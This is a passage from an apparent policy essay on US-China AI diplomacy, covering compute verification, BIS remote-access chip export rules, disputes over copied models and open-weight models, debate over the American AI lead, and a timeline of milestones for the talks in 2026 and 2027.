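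Hidden data centres are the other weak point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper acknowledges that this figure rests on one study and that researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate concealment. It also acknowledges that it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and it leaves open what should happen after someone detects cheating.

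Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. But these methods depend more than the others on employees being able to speak, which is a serious problem in China and a lesser but still significant one in the United States. The researchers expect that cheats will be able to get round the hardware methods until much more research is done. They are optimistic that engineers can solve these problems, because they found a plausible answer to every one they identified, but it will take much more work to turn those answers into devices that both armed forces would trust.

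### Trust, chips and copied models

Low trust is the most obvious obstacle, and also the easiest to exaggerate. Sun Chenghao argues that a notification system can work without strategic trust, as long as both sides accept that both countries are vulnerable. But George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told The Straits Times that the talks will produce substance only after the two sides build trust. Each may be right about a different kind of agreement. A government can check a warning about a hospital against the hospital's own records, but it would need to trust the other side much more before it stopped training models.

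American export controls are a more concrete problem. On 15 November 2026 (16 November in many reports), four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing the chips, and BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop them getting round existing restrictions.

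The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere. American companies in those countries do not need these licences if they report their shipments.

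The 750-chip limit is 7.5% of the size of the 10,000-chip site in *How to Catch a GPU*. The comparison is rough, because the rule relies on companies checking who their customers are and the paper doesn't establish the smallest site that outsiders could find. But it suggests that the US government already worries about amounts of computing power that may be well below what it could reliably detect in a hidden Chinese data centre.

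China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the chip dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. If she is right, the dispute gives China a reason to keep talking about AI, but also to make its cooperation depend on chips.

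The rule may not be permanent. BIS reviews licences case by case, so the administration could relax the controls in practice without new legislation. The law firm WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the power to regulate the rental of computing capacity (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had earlier advised that such services fell outside its rules and had supported a bill that would have expanded its authority.

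Baker and colleagues suggest a way to turn this obstacle into an incentive. If the United States could verify how Chinese customers used American chips, it might replace some broad bans with narrower ones. China would get more computing power, and American companies would sell more chips. The idea depends on the same unfinished technology as a training limit, and on China wanting the chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry.

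The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models is easier to keep separate from safety. In September, Washington accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Chen thought later meetings could discuss the matter. The two governments can argue about copying and still report accidents, just as they argue about trade while their navies discuss safety at sea. But the dispute would matter for a training limit, because a company that can copy a restricted model cheaply doesn't have to train one.

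An agreement on open-weight models could only cover future releases, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely on these models to win users abroad, so American negotiators would have to offer something in return. Requiring a safety test before release would burden China less than a ban, and the requirement could apply equally to American companies.

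### Does the American lead help or hinder?

Bessent sees no conflict between talking to China and staying ahead of it. He told CNBC on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the human-control pledge had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times. This implies that a country can talk safely while it is ahead. That reasoning suits an incident channel, which requires the leader to give up almost nothing, better than a training limit, which might require the United States to give up some of the lead that supposedly makes the talks safe.

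In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. With an eight-month lead, for example, they could slow by at most eight months in total. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible, partly through export controls. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, though this doesn't make his reasoning wrong. The limit applies only if China continues at full speed, so an agreement that slowed both countries would remove it.

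Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that any American lead in AI would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in general capability, yet Americans keep hearing that China is about to win. She argues that Americans mistake China's plans for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Its scientists are not returning in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

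Qian's interviews were informal, and a small lead in a fast-moving field might be fragile. But she identifies a weakness in the plan to get ahead first and be careful later. Unless its supporters say in advance how large a lead is enough, they can always ask for more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations adds that China is unwilling to accept its present position because it is close enough to believe it can catch up.

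Chinese officials and scholars say the main problem is the American attitude. According to Chen, Beijing objects to a "zero sum" mindset in which Washington tries to widen the gap. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China wanted to continue the Dialogue, but also wanted the UN to have a central role in "a fairer and more equitable" system of AI governance. Trump rejects global regulation, so the two governments disagree about where any wider rules should come from. This disagreement need not stop bilateral talks, but it makes them harder to extend to other countries.

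### What would show progress?

Experts have been cautious about the prospects, and none quoted here gave a probability. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considered the alert system easily within reach but doubted that the two sides would use it well. He expected little change in their competition.

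Several dates in the following months will give some evidence.

| Date | Event | Sign of progress | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Named contacts for the incident channel, or written terms for the guardrails | Another promise to keep talking |
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies' deadline for external auditors | Auditors who must report serious incidents to the government | Missed deadline, or auditors with no access |
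| January 2027 | Deadline for the US-China trade truce | Extension, with the AI talks unaffected | Either side suspends the Dialogue |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the export rule | Licensing terms that reward verified civilian use | Chinese countermeasures |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies' deadline for minimum standards | Published standards | Standards that only the companies can see |
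| Early February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force's report falls due | A national duty to report AI incidents | No mention of reporting |
| Mid-February 2027 | Existing data centres need licences to keep serving Chinese companies | Clear decisions on applications | Sudden cut-offs and retaliation |

Some of the best signs of progress could come at any time. Beijing could confirm the human-control pledge in writing, or both governments could send the people who test models to the next round of talks. A routine test message would show that the incident channel exists. A stronger sign would be one government using the channel to report an accident of its own that the other hadn't noticed, and getting a reply.
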